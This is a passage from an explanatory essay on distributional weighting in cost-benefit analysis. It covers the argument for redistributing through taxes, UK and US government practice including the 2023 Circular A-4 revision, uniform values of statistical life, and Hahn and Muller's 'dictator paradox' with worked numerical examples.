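which is what they had before. This is true at every income, so nobody has a reason to work more or less. The government has collected the programme's total benefit and can use it to pay the costs. If anything is left over, it can make everyone better off. The programme with the largest unweighted net benefit leaves the most to share, however much the government cares about the poor.

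Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, applied the argument to law. In their example, courts could make everyone pay for the harm they cause in accidents, or make the rich pay more and the poor less. Unequal damages would lead rich people to take too many precautions and poor people too few. Compared with equal treatment, the poorest people, who have no income, gain $500 and the richest, who earn $100,000, lose $1,000. If incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, the average person loses $250.

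The government can achieve the same distribution with equal damages by raising the income tax rate from 20 per cent to 21.5 per cent and increasing the payment to people with no income from $2,000 to $2,500. Everyone then has the same income after taxes and accident costs as they would under unequal damages, and the same incentive to work. But the government has $250 per person left over, because people now take sensible precautions.

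Kaplow and Shavell add that courts are badly placed to help the poor. Few people are ever involved in a lawsuit, and a rule that favours plaintiffs will sometimes favour a rich plaintiff over a poor defendant. If the two sides have a contract, the price will usually adjust. For example, a law that gives tenants costly new rights is likely to raise rents.

### What the tax argument assumes

The proof requires benefits to depend on what people earn. Suppose a programme instead benefits people with a talent for earning money, whether or not they use that talent. If the government taxes high incomes to take the benefit back, a talented person can work less, avoid some of the tax and keep the benefit. The tax then discourages work, and the programme does nothing to offset this. Hylland and Zeckhauser found the same problem with programmes that people enjoy more when they have more free time.

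People with the same income also have to benefit equally. A new runway might cost poor people who live under the flight path $600 each and cost other poor people nothing. If the government sends every poor person $60, most will gain but those under the flight path will still be much worse off. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that a government could reasonably give up some of the total benefit to avoid such differences. Avoiding them doesn't always favour programmes for the poor. If two programmes would each miss a random half of the people at every income, Hylland and Zeckhauser would choose the one whose benefits go mainly to the rich, because missing out hurts the rich less, and use taxes to compensate the poor.

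Differences in taste can matter too. Poor American households spend a larger share of their budgets on fuel and electricity than rich ones do, so a carbon tax takes a larger share of their income. *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* (Craig, Lloyd and Moore, 2025) shows that whether this justifies a lower carbon tax depends on why poor households spend more of their money this way. If anyone on a low income would do the same, the government can offset the effect through income tax. If these households would buy more fuel than others at any income, perhaps because of where they live, the government can learn something from their purchases that it can't learn from their income, and a lower carbon tax may help them at a lower cost than income tax can.

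To tell the two explanations apart, Craig and colleagues compared the spending of rich and poor households with survey answers about how people would spend extra income. The patterns matched closely, so differences in income explained almost all of the variation. A carbon tax equal to the damage from emissions would add about 40 cents to each dollar spent on fuel and electricity, and concern for the poor lowered the best rate by only 0.2 cents. So the tax argument seems to hold well here, provided the government adjusts income tax. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) work out more generally which differences in taste justify interfering with a market.

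Legal scholars have proposed other exceptions, some of which Choi summarises. Christine Jolls argues that people may respond less to redistribution through legal rules than to the same redistribution through taxes, so the rules may discourage work less. Kaplow and Shavell answer that if people misjudge how much a legal rule will cost them, they could just as easily overestimate it. Chris Sanchirico argues that if a person's chance of being sued helps predict their earning ability even when their income is known, courts can redistribute in ways that income tax cannot.

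### When taxes do not adjust

Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that a government chooses its programmes and taxes in a single decision. This political assumption is the one most open to doubt, and they admit that real governments decide things one at a time. They write that if decisions about taxes and programmes were completely independent, a group that wanted to help the poor should try to do so through both.

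Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that adopting the rule in the example with a suitable tax change is better than rejecting it, but not that adopting it alone is better. Without the tax change, the rule leaves Bob $100 richer and Ann $60 poorer, which is much worse than rejecting it if a dollar matters ten times as much to Ann as to Bob.

Liscow argues that the effects of a policy on rich and poor often "stick", meaning that politicians don't offset them later. Suppose a park costs $1 million to build. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one, residents of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, and a park would add equally to wellbeing in either place. A city that goes by willingness to pay will build a park only in the rich neighbourhood. According to the tax argument, the government should then use taxes to compensate the poor, but no government revises its tax rates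 each time it builds a park. If the city keeps choosing this way, the rich neighbourhood will end up with parks, clean air and safe roads that the poor one lacks.

Liscow calls it an open question how often such effects last. He cites political scientists' work on why governments fail to adjust, and his own study of court orders about school funding. He advises supporting efficient policies when the government compensates the poor or when the policies are neutral, like the laundromat policy.

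Kaplow and Shavell had anticipated the complaint that taxes do too little for the poor. They thought courts were unlikely to redistribute much without legislators noticing. If legislators would reverse whatever courts gave the poor, favouring the poor in court would be pointless. But this reply assumes legislators keep track of how legal rules affect rich and poor, which Liscow doubts. It also has little bearing on elected councils and government agencies, which choose where to build parks and flood defences without going to court.

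### Is efficiency biased?

Choi makes three objections to Liscow's claim that efficient policies are often biased towards the rich. The most important is that whether a policy favours the rich depends on who pays for it as well as who benefits. If residents of the rich neighbourhood pay the whole $1 million for their park, they come out $1 million ahead and nobody in the poor neighbourhood loses anything. If the money comes from general taxation and the poor neighbourhood contributes a tenth, its residents pay $100,000 for a park they don't get.

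This doesn't fully answer Liscow, because rich people may pay most of the cost only because the tax system is progressive. Progressive taxes are supposed to help the poor. If the government returns the extra money to rich people as parks and roads, on the grounds that they would pay more for them, the poor lose much of that help.

Choi also points out that a law protecting everyone's property equally counts as biased under Liscow's definition, because rich people have more property to protect. Most people wouldn't call such a law unfair. Liscow's definition depends only on whether people get more of something as their income rises, not on whether they have a right to it.

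Finally, Choi thinks the line between biased and neutral policies is arbitrary, because someone who wants more redistribution has no reason to stop once a policy is neutral, and should care how much each policy favors the rich or the poor, not just whether it does. This is a good reason to measure effects on rich and poor instead of labeling policies biased or neutral, but it doesn't justify ignoring those effects when taxes won't adjust.

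### Weights based on the cost of redistribution

In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, Hendren (2014) offers a compromise. He asks whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers through the actual income tax, given that people change how much they earn when taxes change. He weights each person's gain or loss by what it costs the government to give people on that income one more dollar.

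If taxes didn't affect behaviour, giving someone a dollar would cost the government a dollar and every weight would be 1. Using US tax returns from 2012 and published estimates of how people respond to taxes, Hendren finds that giving a dollar to people at the bottom costs about $1.15, because some of them change how much they earn to get larger tax credits. Cutting taxes by a dollar for people at the top costs only about $0.65, because they then earn more and pay tax on the extra income. The weights fall below 1 at an income of about $43,000. Taking a dollar from the poor can therefore fund about $1.77 for the rich, while taking a dollar from the rich funds only about $0.57 for the poor.

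With these weights, the rule that gives Bob $100 and costs Ann $60 narrowly fails, because his gain counts as $65 and her loss as $69. Yet Hylland and Zeckhauser's method left $40 to share. The results differ because in their model people can get the rule's benefits by earning more, so the rule encourages work by as much as the compensating tax discourages it. Equal weights suit rules of this kind. Hendren's weights suit rules that benefit the same people whatever they earn, as a rule that raises the value of inherited land might, because nothing then offsets the tax's effect on work.

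Hendren's weights differ by at most a factor of two in the main estimates, far less than the factor of ten between Ann and Bob when eta is 1. They measure how much it costs to move money between rich and poor, not how much the money matters to each. That cost is important to someone who wants to help the poor. An analyst who weighted Ann's dollars ten times as heavily as Bob's would approve a project that gave Ann $100 and cost Bob $900. But Hendren's figures imply that if the government instead took the $900 from people like Bob through income tax, it could give people like Ann about $510. The project therefore makes sense only if the government won't make that tax change.

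The estimates depend on how strongly people respond to taxes, which varies between countries. Hendren cites a study of France in which the weights for the highest earners are close to zero, because cutting their taxes nearly pays for itself. The method is most reliable for small changes and for policies that affect people on the same income equally.

Some economists also treat weights like Hendren's as evidence of a society's values, because a government that valued each person's dollars in these proportions would consider its existing tax schedule ideal. Lockwood and Weinzierl, in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, inferred weights in this way from US taxes between 1979 and 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the moral relevance of the method or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make about welfare. This is less of a problem for Hendren's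 own test, which depends only on what compensation would cost.

### Richer people later and richer people now

The philosopher John Broome accuses economists in general of the inconsistency that Stanton found in climate models. In *Climate Matters*, he notes that a kilo of rice will probably add less to people's wellbeing in a hundred years than it does today, because people will be richer. He thinks this is a good reason to give less weight to future goods, and says it is economists' main reason for doing so. Yet when the same economists add up benefits to rich and poor people alive today, they generally ignore the fact that an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's wellbeing.

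An economist can reply that future benefits should also be discounted because money can earn a return. If $100 invested at 4 per cent would grow to about $5,050 in a century, a government shouldn't spend $100 on a project that will give people only $1,000 by then. This reasoning doesn't depend on how rich those people will be, so it is consistent with counting every dollar equally today. Analysts who calculate their discount rate by multiplying eta by expected growth, as the UK Treasury does for part of its rate, can't use this argument. The argument also has the same weakness as the one about taxes, because people in the next century will benefit from the better investment only if somebody makes it.

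## How do governments weight gains and losses by income?

A government that doesn't expect its taxes to make up for the effects of each policy can correct for income within the cost-benefit analysis. Before adding up gains and losses, analysts multiply each group's amounts by a distributional weight, which is above 1 for groups with incomes below a reference level and below 1 for richer groups. The UK Treasury publishes a formula for these weights. The US government allowed agencies to use them from 2023 but withdrew the permission in early 2025. Agencies in both countries rarely use weights when they assess regulations.

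### From a social welfare function to a weight

Suppose a utilitarian government adds up the utility *v*(*m*) that each person gets from their money, *m*. If a policy changes people's money by small amounts *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, total utility changes by about

*v*′(*m*₁) × *d*₁ + *v*′(*m*₂) × *d*₂ + …

Each person's dollars therefore count in proportion to their marginal utility of money. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so analysts divide every term by the marginal utility of money at a reference income, usually the national median, *M*. That removes the unit and turns the total back into dollars. The weight on someone with income *m* is then *v*′(*m*) / *v*′(*M*). If marginal utility is proportional to income to the power −η, as economists usually assume,

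weight = (*M* / *m*)^η.

Ann and Bob's park adds equally to the wellbeing of each, but Ann would pay $300 for it on her income of $20,000 and Bob would pay $3,000 on his $200,000. If the median income is $80,000 and eta is 1, Ann's weight is 4 and Bob's is 0.4, so both benefits count as $1,200. As Acland and Greenberg explain, we can think of weighted willingness to pay as what people would pay if they all had the median income.

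The formula suits small changes, but a large gain makes a person richer as they receive it, so the last dollar should count for less than the first.

Acland and Greenberg acknowledge that a weighted total can't be used to determine whether the winners could compensate the losers, so an analyst has to choose between applying the Kaldor-Hicks test and measuring wellbeing. They choose wellbeing. Some people get more wellbeing than others from something they would pay the same amount for, and the weights are accurate only if such people are equally common in the groups being compared. No data can confirm this assumption, but it is weaker than assuming that any two individuals are alike.

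### Correcting for income or favouring the poor

Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are worse off, add up *g*(*v*(*m*)) instead of *v*(*m*). Their weights therefore have two parts:

[*v*′(*m*) / *v*′(*M*)] × [*g*′(*v*(*m*)) / *g*′(*v*(*M*))]

Acland and Greenberg call the first bracket a utility weight and the second an equity weight. The utility weight corrects for richer people's willingness to pay more for the same gain in wellbeing, while the equity weight gives extra priority to the poor. They want analysts to apply utility weights and let politicians decide on any extra priority.

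Their main reason is that a total with equity weights hides what a policy does. Suppose that, after utility weighting, policy A gives the rich a gain of 100 and the poor a loss of 25, while policy B gives the rich a loss of 100 and the poor a gain of 75. With an equity weight of 2 on the poor, both policies score 50, so a minister who sees only the scores can't tell that A raises total wellbeing by 75 and widens the gap between rich and poor, while B lowers total wellbeing by 25 and narrows the gap.

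Acland and Greenberg would instead report the equity weight at which the verdict changes. For policy A it is 4, so a minister should reject A only if the wellbeing of the poor matters more than four times as much as that of the rich. For policy B it is 1.33. Most people would find it easier to say whether their own weight is above or below such a number than to name it exactly. But the method compares each policy with doing nothing, so it can't rank A against B directly.

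Someone who thinks that priority for the worse off is part of what makes an outcome good, rather than a separate goal, will still want a single total. Acland and Greenberg admit that they have no answer to this view.

Analysts can often skip the weights. If a policy helps the poor and its unweighted total is positive, or harms the poor and its total is negative, weighting only strengthens the conclusion. This was true of 16 of the 26 American welfare-to-work programmes in a review that Acland and Greenberg use. In one of the others, in Riverside, California, each participant lost $2,238 on average, while everybody else gained $2,605 per participant. The unweighted total is a net gain of $367 per participant, which becomes a net loss when the participants' losses are given more weight.

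### The UK formula

The UK government publishes its formula in the *Green Book* of February 2026:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Both medians are for equivalised income, which is household income adjusted for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better on £30,000 than a family of four does. A group at half the national median gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and a group at twice the median gets about 0.41. The table compares these weights with those for exponents of 1, 1.4 (which the US government recommended in 2023) and 1.61 (the average that Acland and Greenberg found in 158 studies).

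| Group's income relative to the national median | Exponent 1 | 1.3 (UK) | 1.4 (US, 2023) | 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 | 6.06 | 6.96 | 9.32 |
| Half | 2 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 3.05 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Four times | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Suppose a new bus service would cost £5 million and be worth £3 million to its passengers, whose incomes are half the national median. The taxpayers who fund it have incomes near the median, so their weight is 1.

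| | Passengers' gain | Taxpayers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | £3.0 million | £5.0 million | −£2.0 million |
| Weighted | £7.4 million | £5.0 million | +£2.4 million |

Weighting changes the service's result from a fail to a pass, and any exponent above about 0.74 would do the same. But if the passengers had to pay the £5 million themselves through fares, the costs and benefits would both get a weight of 2.46, and the service would fail even with weights.

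The UK government requires analysts who use weights to present both weighted and unweighted estimates, so a minister would see both totals for the bus service. It does not require weights in every appraisal. If a proposal's effects on different groups are small, analysts need only describe them. If the effects are significant, analysts should set out the benefits and costs to each group, perhaps in simple money terms. If the effects are very large, or redistribution is one of the proposal's aims, they should estimate the effects on each group's welfare.

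The 2026 text says that analysts "may" weight costs and benefits. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) reports that the 2003 edition was firmer and told analysts to justify not using weights. Changing the exponent is less likely to change results much. If the Treasury adopted an exponent of 1.25, as Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026, the weight at half the median income would fall only from 2.46 to 2.38.

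### Who ends up with the gains

An analyst has to know who gains and who loses before applying weights, and the people a policy is meant to help may not keep the benefit. If the bus service makes its neighbourhood more attractive, landlords can charge more. If rents rise by £2 million in total and the landlords' incomes are twice the national median, the passengers keep only £1 million of their gain, which counts as £2.5 million, and the landlords' £2 million counts as £0.8 million. The weighted benefit is now £3.3 million, so the service fails.

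The unweighted total is still −£2 million, because the landlords gain exactly what the tenants lose. Conventional analysts don't have to trace such transfers, which is much of the appeal of counting every pound equally. Analysts who use weights do have to trace them, because a pound that moves from someone at twice the median income to someone at half of it adds about £2.06 to the weighted total.

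Costs are usually harder to trace than benefits. Acland and Greenberg note that a firm facing a new safety rule may raise its prices, pay lower wages or accept lower profits, and each affects different people.

The result also depends on accurate income data. If the bus passengers' median income were 70 per cent of the national median instead of 50 per cent, their weight would be 1.59 and the service would fail the cost-benefit test by about £0.2 million. The UK government suggests testing how much such uncertainty affects the result.

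Even accurate data on a group's median income can give the wrong weight. Suppose a group has two households, one with half the national median income and the other with one and a half times that median. The group's median equals the national one, so its weight is 1. But the households' individual weights are 2.46 and 0.59, which average 1.53. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Daniel Acland warns that weights calculated from the middle of an income band are too low for this reason. He also warns against using income before tax and benefits, which makes poor households look poorer than they are and rich ones richer.

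### The American revision of 2023

US agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued it in 2003. In the 2003 text, OMB asked agencies to describe distributional effects separately from effects on efficiency, and didn't mention weights.

On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden asked OMB to propose ways of taking the distribution of costs and benefits into account. OMB published a draft of its revised *Circular A-4* (2023) on 6 April 2023 and the final version in November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) traces the changes between the two. Both versions let agencies weight benefits and costs by income and recommended an elasticity of 1.4. The final version added in a footnote that an agency could use another value if it suited a particular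 regulation better.

Agencies that used weights still had to publish conventional estimates. But they could treat the weighted figure as their main estimate of a regulation's net benefits, unless it was less informative about the effects on welfare. The UK government also requires both figures, but its guidance doesn't specify which should be the main estimate.

The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. In early 2025 the Trump administration rescinded it, as Robinson recounts, and OMB brought back the 2003 text, so agencies had less than a year to try the weights. The first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, accompanied a December 2024 proposal on testing talc cosmetics for asbestos. Acland worked on the analysis at the Food and Drug Administration.

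The wider requirement for cost-benefit analysis was still in dispute in November 2026. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, highlights an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the requirement should not cover rules about taxes and transfers. The return to the 2003 text makes this question more urgent, because an unweighted total counts a pure transfer as zero whether the money goes to the rich or the poor.

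### What the reviewers objected to

OMB had asked nine outside experts to review the draft. One of them, the economist Glenn Blomquist, later compared their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). He concludes that all but one wanted the conventional figure to remain the main estimate. The exception, Christina Romer, didn't say which figure should be the main one, but wanted agencies to show costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights.

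Joseph Aldy feared that a weighted total wouldn't show whether a rule did the poorest tenth of households more good than harm. Joseph Cordes stressed how hard it is to find out who finally bears a cost, and preferred to leave the weighing to politicians. Several reviewers pointed out that agencies already value everyone's risk of death at the same average amount, which gives poor people's safety more weight than their willingness to pay would. William Pizer worked through an example in which the weights tended to matter much more than a policy's effects on efficiency.

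Scott Farrow objected that OMB's case for an elasticity of 1.4 rested on a single very long footnote, and that economists had not yet settled on a standard value. He wanted the main analysis to keep using an elasticity of zero, which is equivalent to the conventional practice of adding up unweighted dollars. He argued that agencies have always used zero and that it makes transfers cancel out.

Blomquist had a different worry. If agencies encourage economists to put weights into the main estimate, he argued, the economists will become members of the policy team, and cost-benefit analysis may lose the reputation for objectivity that has helped it survive under presidents of both parties.

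OMB kept the weights and its elasticity of 1.4, and Blomquist asks in his subtitle whether it ignored a consensus. His quotations suggest that the consensus fell short of rejecting weighting. Kenneth Gillingham strongly recommended allowing a weighted analysis next to the standard one, and Cary Coglianese supported weights as an occasional supplement. Only Kip Viscusi wanted to delete the section on weighting. Cordes (2026) agrees that by 2023 research had advanced enough to justify a substantial update of the circular. OMB could have met many of the objections to the headline figure, though not the doubts about data, by presenting the two totals side by side, as the UK does, but with the unweighted one first.

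It would also have left open who chooses the exponent. A single value for the whole government, set in advance, at least prevents analysts from picking whichever exponent makes a favoured policy pass. The footnote in the final circular weakened that protection. Whoever sets the value makes a decision with large consequences. As the table above shows, moving the exponent from 1 to 1.61 more than doubles the weight at a quarter of the median income.

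### Is weighting practical?

Critics often complained that agencies couldn't do the calculations. In August 2023, former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and editors of its journal told OMB that in most cases agencies "do not have the experience or tools to do this". Acland answers with a method that needs less data than the critics assume.

He calculates what he calls a population weight, the ratio of a weighted cost or benefit to the unweighted one. Let *w* be each person's distributional weight and *x* be anything that is proportional to the policy's effect on them. Then

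population weight = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …) / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + …)

If a rule raises the price of a cosmetic, for example, *x* can be the number of ounces each household buys. The analyst doesn't need to know how much the price per ounce will rise, because the increase cancels out of the fraction's numerator and denominator. The analyst then multiplies the agency's existing estimate of the total cost by the population weight to get the weighted cost.

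The analyst still needs a sample of people like those the policy affects. For a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, Acland selected people from a large census survey by their occupation, industry and state, using public data on temperatures and working conditions. He didn't know the programming language needed to sort several thousand weather files, so he had ChatGPT write the program, which took a few hours.

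Teachers in Head Start, a federal programme for young children from poor families, had a weight of 0.71. He had expected it to be well above 1, but many of the teachers live with someone who earns much more. Weighting changed the heat rule's ratio of benefits to costs only slightly, from 1.18 to 1.29, because neither the workers nor the people who would pay for the rule were especially rich or poor on average.

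Weighting mattered more for the talc rule. Although the same consumers would get the benefits and pay the higher prices, Acland found a population weight of 1.40 on the benefits and 1.96 on the costs, because the costs fell more heavily on poorer households. If the unweighted benefit to consumers were $10 million and the cost $9 million, the weighted benefit would be about $14 million and the weighted cost about $17.6 million, turning a net benefit of $1 million into a net cost of about $3.6 million.

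These examples are good evidence that a skilled analyst can weight a real regulation with existing data, but they also show how much the result can depend on a single assumption. Acland gives costs that fall on a company's shareholders a weight of 1.03, which is higher than one would expect. Household shareholders have a weight of only 0.45, but non-profit organisations own almost 40 per cent of US shares, and Acland assumes that the benefits of their work are spread evenly across the population, which gives those benefits a weight of 2.04. Many of the largest non-profit investors are university endowments, and if the people who benefit from non-profits had an average weight of 1, the weight on the companies' costs would fall to about 0.6.

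The figure of 2.04 also means that a benefit everyone shares equally counts for about twice its money value, because the very high weights on poor people pull the average up. Acland estimates a weight of 0.51 on the cost to federal taxpayers. A programme funded by federal taxes that spread its benefits evenly would therefore pass a weighted cost-benefit test even if those benefits were worth only a quarter of its cost. This supports Pizer's concern that weights can swamp efficiency. The argument for redistributing through taxes is also strongest in this case, since the government could do more good by sending everyone an equal share of the money.

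To stop very poor groups from dominating every result, Acland keeps the weights between 0.2 and 5. About 85 per cent of US households have incomes that give them weights within these limits. He says the limits are arbitrary and that what matters is for analysts to agree on them, so that their results are comparable. The limits also reflect how little economists know about the value of money at extreme incomes. But the upper limit means that a dollar counts the same for someone on $14,000 a year as for someone with almost nothing, which brings back part of the problem the weights were meant to solve.

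### How often governments do it

When OMB defended its revision in 2023, it noted that the UK had been using weighted analysis "for two decades". Cecot and colleagues checked how often governments had done so by searching 907 cost-benefit analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020 for any real discussion, in words or numbers, of how a policy would affect a particular group of people.

| | US | UK | EU |
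|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analyses | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Discussed effects on a group of people | 17 (9%) | 28 (6%) | 15 (7%) |
| Estimated a group's net benefits | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. For the US, Cecot and colleagues searched only analyses that put a money value on at least some benefits and some costs, and they could find only 45 of the 54. The true American share may therefore be higher than 9 per cent. For the UK and the EU, they searched every document for the words "distributional" and "equality" and read those that contained either. They also left out most decisions about taxes and public spending, where the UK Treasury's guidance matters most, so these figures may understate how often British officials use weights.

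Still, practice has lagged behind guidance. Only five of the 489 British analyses used weights, although the official manual had encouraged them since 2003. Practice also lagged in America, despite political attention to the issue. Cecot and colleagues also looked at the first two years of the Biden administration, before the new circular, and found eight analyses that discussed distribution. Seven did so in connection with environmental justice, but none estimated a group's net benefits.

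Missing data are part of the explanation. Cecot and colleagues also think that officials may find it inconvenient to publish figures showing who loses, and that governments know too little about each other's experience. They cite OMB's claim about the UK as an example of such a misunderstanding.

One department produced all five British analyses that used weights. Two were about help with energy bills for poor households, two about rises in the minimum wage, and one about home energy efficiency. Most of these policies were mainly transfers, and an unweighted total is of little use in judging transfers. The 2018 analysis of energy bills used weights from 5.3 for the poorest tenth of households to 0.3 for the richest tenth. But Cecot and colleagues found no breakdown of who would pay for the subsidy, so the analysis did not show the net effect on any income group.

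The minimum-wage analyses had a similar gap. In 2020 the department estimated that employers would pay £1.7 billion more, of which £1.4 billion would go into wages. It weighted the workers' gain, which came to £2 billion after weighting, but left the employers' cost unweighted. That is reasonable only if the people who ultimately pay have incomes near the national median. If shops raised their prices and their customers were as poor as their staff, the customers' losses should get the same weight as the workers' gains, and the policy would no longer show a net benefit.

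## What happens when everyone's life or time gets the same price?

Most agencies correct for income without using explicit weights. They put one price on a given reduction in the risk of death, and sometimes on an hour of travel time, regardless of who benefits. This corrects the benefits of a policy but not its costs. Protecting a poor person counts as much as protecting a rich one, but a dollar the poor person spends on that protection counts no more than a dollar a rich person spends. As a result, Bar-Gill found, using an average price can help poor people when taxpayers fund the protection and harm them when they have to pay for it themselves.

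### The weight hidden in an average

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,050 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10.5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10.5 million the value per statistical life. It measures how people trade money for small changes in risk, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gets the same figure by updating the EPA's preferred value to 2021 prices and incomes.

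Hahn and Muller assume that the value per statistical life rises by about 0.7 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. Bob, who has ten times Ann's income, would then pay about five times as much as she would, say $1,750 compared with her $350. The average is $1,050. An agency that uses this average for both implicitly applies a distributional weight of 3 to Ann's willingness to pay and 0.6 to Bob's.

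Write *m* for a person's income, *M* for the median and ε for the 0.7. If someone on the median income would pay the average amount, the hidden weight is

(*M* / *m*)^ε.

The hidden weight follows the UK government's weighting formula, but with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 1.3. For someone with half the median income, the hidden weight is 1.62, while the official weight is 2.46.

British transport planners similarly value an hour saved on the way to work at £11.28 in 2014 prices, whether the commuter travels by bus, car or train. According to the official guidance, quoted in *Audit of Distributional Weight Analysis* (Ojeda-Cabral, Mackie and colleagues, 2023), using each traveller's own willingness to pay would concentrate investment in the areas and types of transport that richer people use. The £11.28 is an average, and it still leans towards the better-off because it gives more weight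 to people who travel often and far. The Department for Transport's *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026) reports that the richest fifth of people drive a car 2.2 times as often as the poorest fifth, and that their trips are 68 per cent longer.

### Equal regard, and Adler's objection

Matthew Adler gives both sides of the argument in a working paper, *Cost benefit analysis and distributional weights*. If analysts used each person's own value of life, instead of one value that counts every death the same, they would recommend putting hazardous sites in poor neighbourhoods rather than rich ones, even if nobody compensated the residents.

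A single value is also simpler. Nobody can observe what a particular person would pay for safety, so analysts who want separate values have to start from an average and adjust it for income, which adds another uncertain number. In transport, they would also need to know travellers' incomes, and only a handful of British transport models divide travellers that way.

Adler objects that a uniform value has no basis in theory. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires the amounts people would really pay, so it can't use an average. In *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*, Adler (2016) derives explicit weights from a social welfare function. These do count poor people's gains for more, but they should apply to costs as well as benefits. He also warns, as Bar-Gill does, that safety standards based on an average value can make poorer customers spend more than they would like.

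Suppose a rule would require mobile home owners to install a safer heater, which costs each owner $700 a year and cuts their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. All of them have Ann's income, so each would pay at most $350 for the extra safety. With the uniform value, the benefit is $1,050 per owner, so the rule passes with a net benefit of $350 each. Yet it leaves every owner $350 worse off by their own valuation and helps nobody else. With explicit weights, the rule would fail, because Ann's weight would multiply both the $350 benefit and the $700 cost.

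Now suppose the government buys the heaters with a tax on people who have Bob's income. Each owner gets for free something worth $350 to them, and someone like Bob loses $700. An analyst who used the owners' own values without weights would reject the scheme. But if a dollar matters ten times as much to Ann as to Bob, her gain matters as much as $3,500 would to him, so the uniform value is right to favor spending his $700 on the heater. Ann would rather have the $700 in cash, which is the usual argument for redistributing through taxes, but if the only alternative is nothing, she should want the agency to use the uniform value.

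### How much the poor can pay before the average hurts them

Most public goods fall between these two cases. Everyone in a city breathes the same air, and both rich and poor pay something towards cleaning it. Hahn and Muller model a government that chooses how much of such a good to provide, when each extra unit costs more than the last. If *q* is the number of units, the total cost is *bq*²/2. Each unit is worth *c* to a low-income group, which pays a share *p* of the cost. That group wants more of the good until the next unit costs it as much as the unit is worth, which happens at

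*q* = *c* / (*pb*).

As *p* approaches zero, the group wants an unlimited amount.

In their numerical example, *b* is 1, and a unit is worth 1 to the low-income group and 2 to a high-income group of the same size. The government gives the groups weights of 2 and 0.5, and the low-income group pays 15 per cent of the cost. The best amount is 4.1 units if the government uses each group's own value, and 5.2 if it uses the average of 1.5 for both. The low-income group would like 6.7, so it prefers the amount based on the average. The high-income group pays for most of the extra units and loses so much that the weighted total falls.

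With these numbers, Hahn and Muller's formulas imply that the low-income group prefers the average value to its own only while it pays less than about 27 per cent of the cost. If it pays half, it wants just 2 units. The government provides 2.4 units if it uses the group's own value and 3 if it uses the average.

Using the average doesn't always increase the amount of the good that the government provides. If the groups are the same size and every dollar counts equally, the average raises one group's value by as much as it lowers the other's, so the government provides the same amount either way. If each group has its own good and pays the whole cost, neither can gain from the average. Campaigners for cleaner air in poor districts therefore need to know who will pay for it before they decide which value to support.

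### The dictator paradox

An agency could instead use people's own values and apply explicit weights to both benefits and costs. That avoids the mistake with the heaters, but Hahn and Muller found that it can let a few households decide the result, which they call the dictator paradox. With the exponent of 1.4 that the US government recommended in 2023, a person's weight grows without limit as their income approaches zero. If the median income is $80,000, someone with a recorded income of $100 gets a weight of about 11,600.

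They tested this on an EPA proposal to lower the limit on fine particles in the air from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 10. They sampled about 242,000 households in 51 counties where the air in 2021 was dirtier than the proposed limit. They estimated the deaths that cleaner air would prevent and assumed that everyone would pay the same amount, about $120 a year, for each microgram removed. The table shows the net benefits in millions of dollars.

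| Level of income data | One value for everyone, no weights | Own values, no weights | Own values, weights on benefits and costs | Own values, weights on benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual households | 367 | 394 | −11,600 | 676 |
| Four income groups | 368 | 406 | 436 | 513 |
| Two income groups | 367 | 425 | 400 | 430 |

When benefits and costs are both weighted using data on individual households, a policy that cost the sample only $74 million appears to do $11.6 billion of harm. Five households with almost no income account for about $7 billion of that. By Hahn and Muller's formula, such households would pay almost nothing for safety, but they still bear the same cost per person as everyone else, and their very large weight multiplies the difference. Averaging incomes within four groups removes the extreme weights, and the policy's benefits again exceed its costs. The uniform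 value has the advantage of giving practically the same answer at every level of detail.

The result also depends on who is assumed to pay. If households pay in proportion to their income, the weighted net benefit is $688 million, well above the unweighted figure. If every household must also pay at least $20 a year, it falls to −$146 million. It becomes negative when the minimum payment exceeds about $17.

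Some of this comes from the data, because a household with almost no recorded income in one year may be living on savings. Hahn and Muller acknowledge that using consumption instead of income might make the results less dramatic. The $11.6 billion is also extremely uncertain, with a standard deviation of $51.4 billion across their simulations. But the underlying problem, that a few very poor households can dominate the result, is general. In their sample, the poorest 1 per cent of households have 98 per cent of the total weight.

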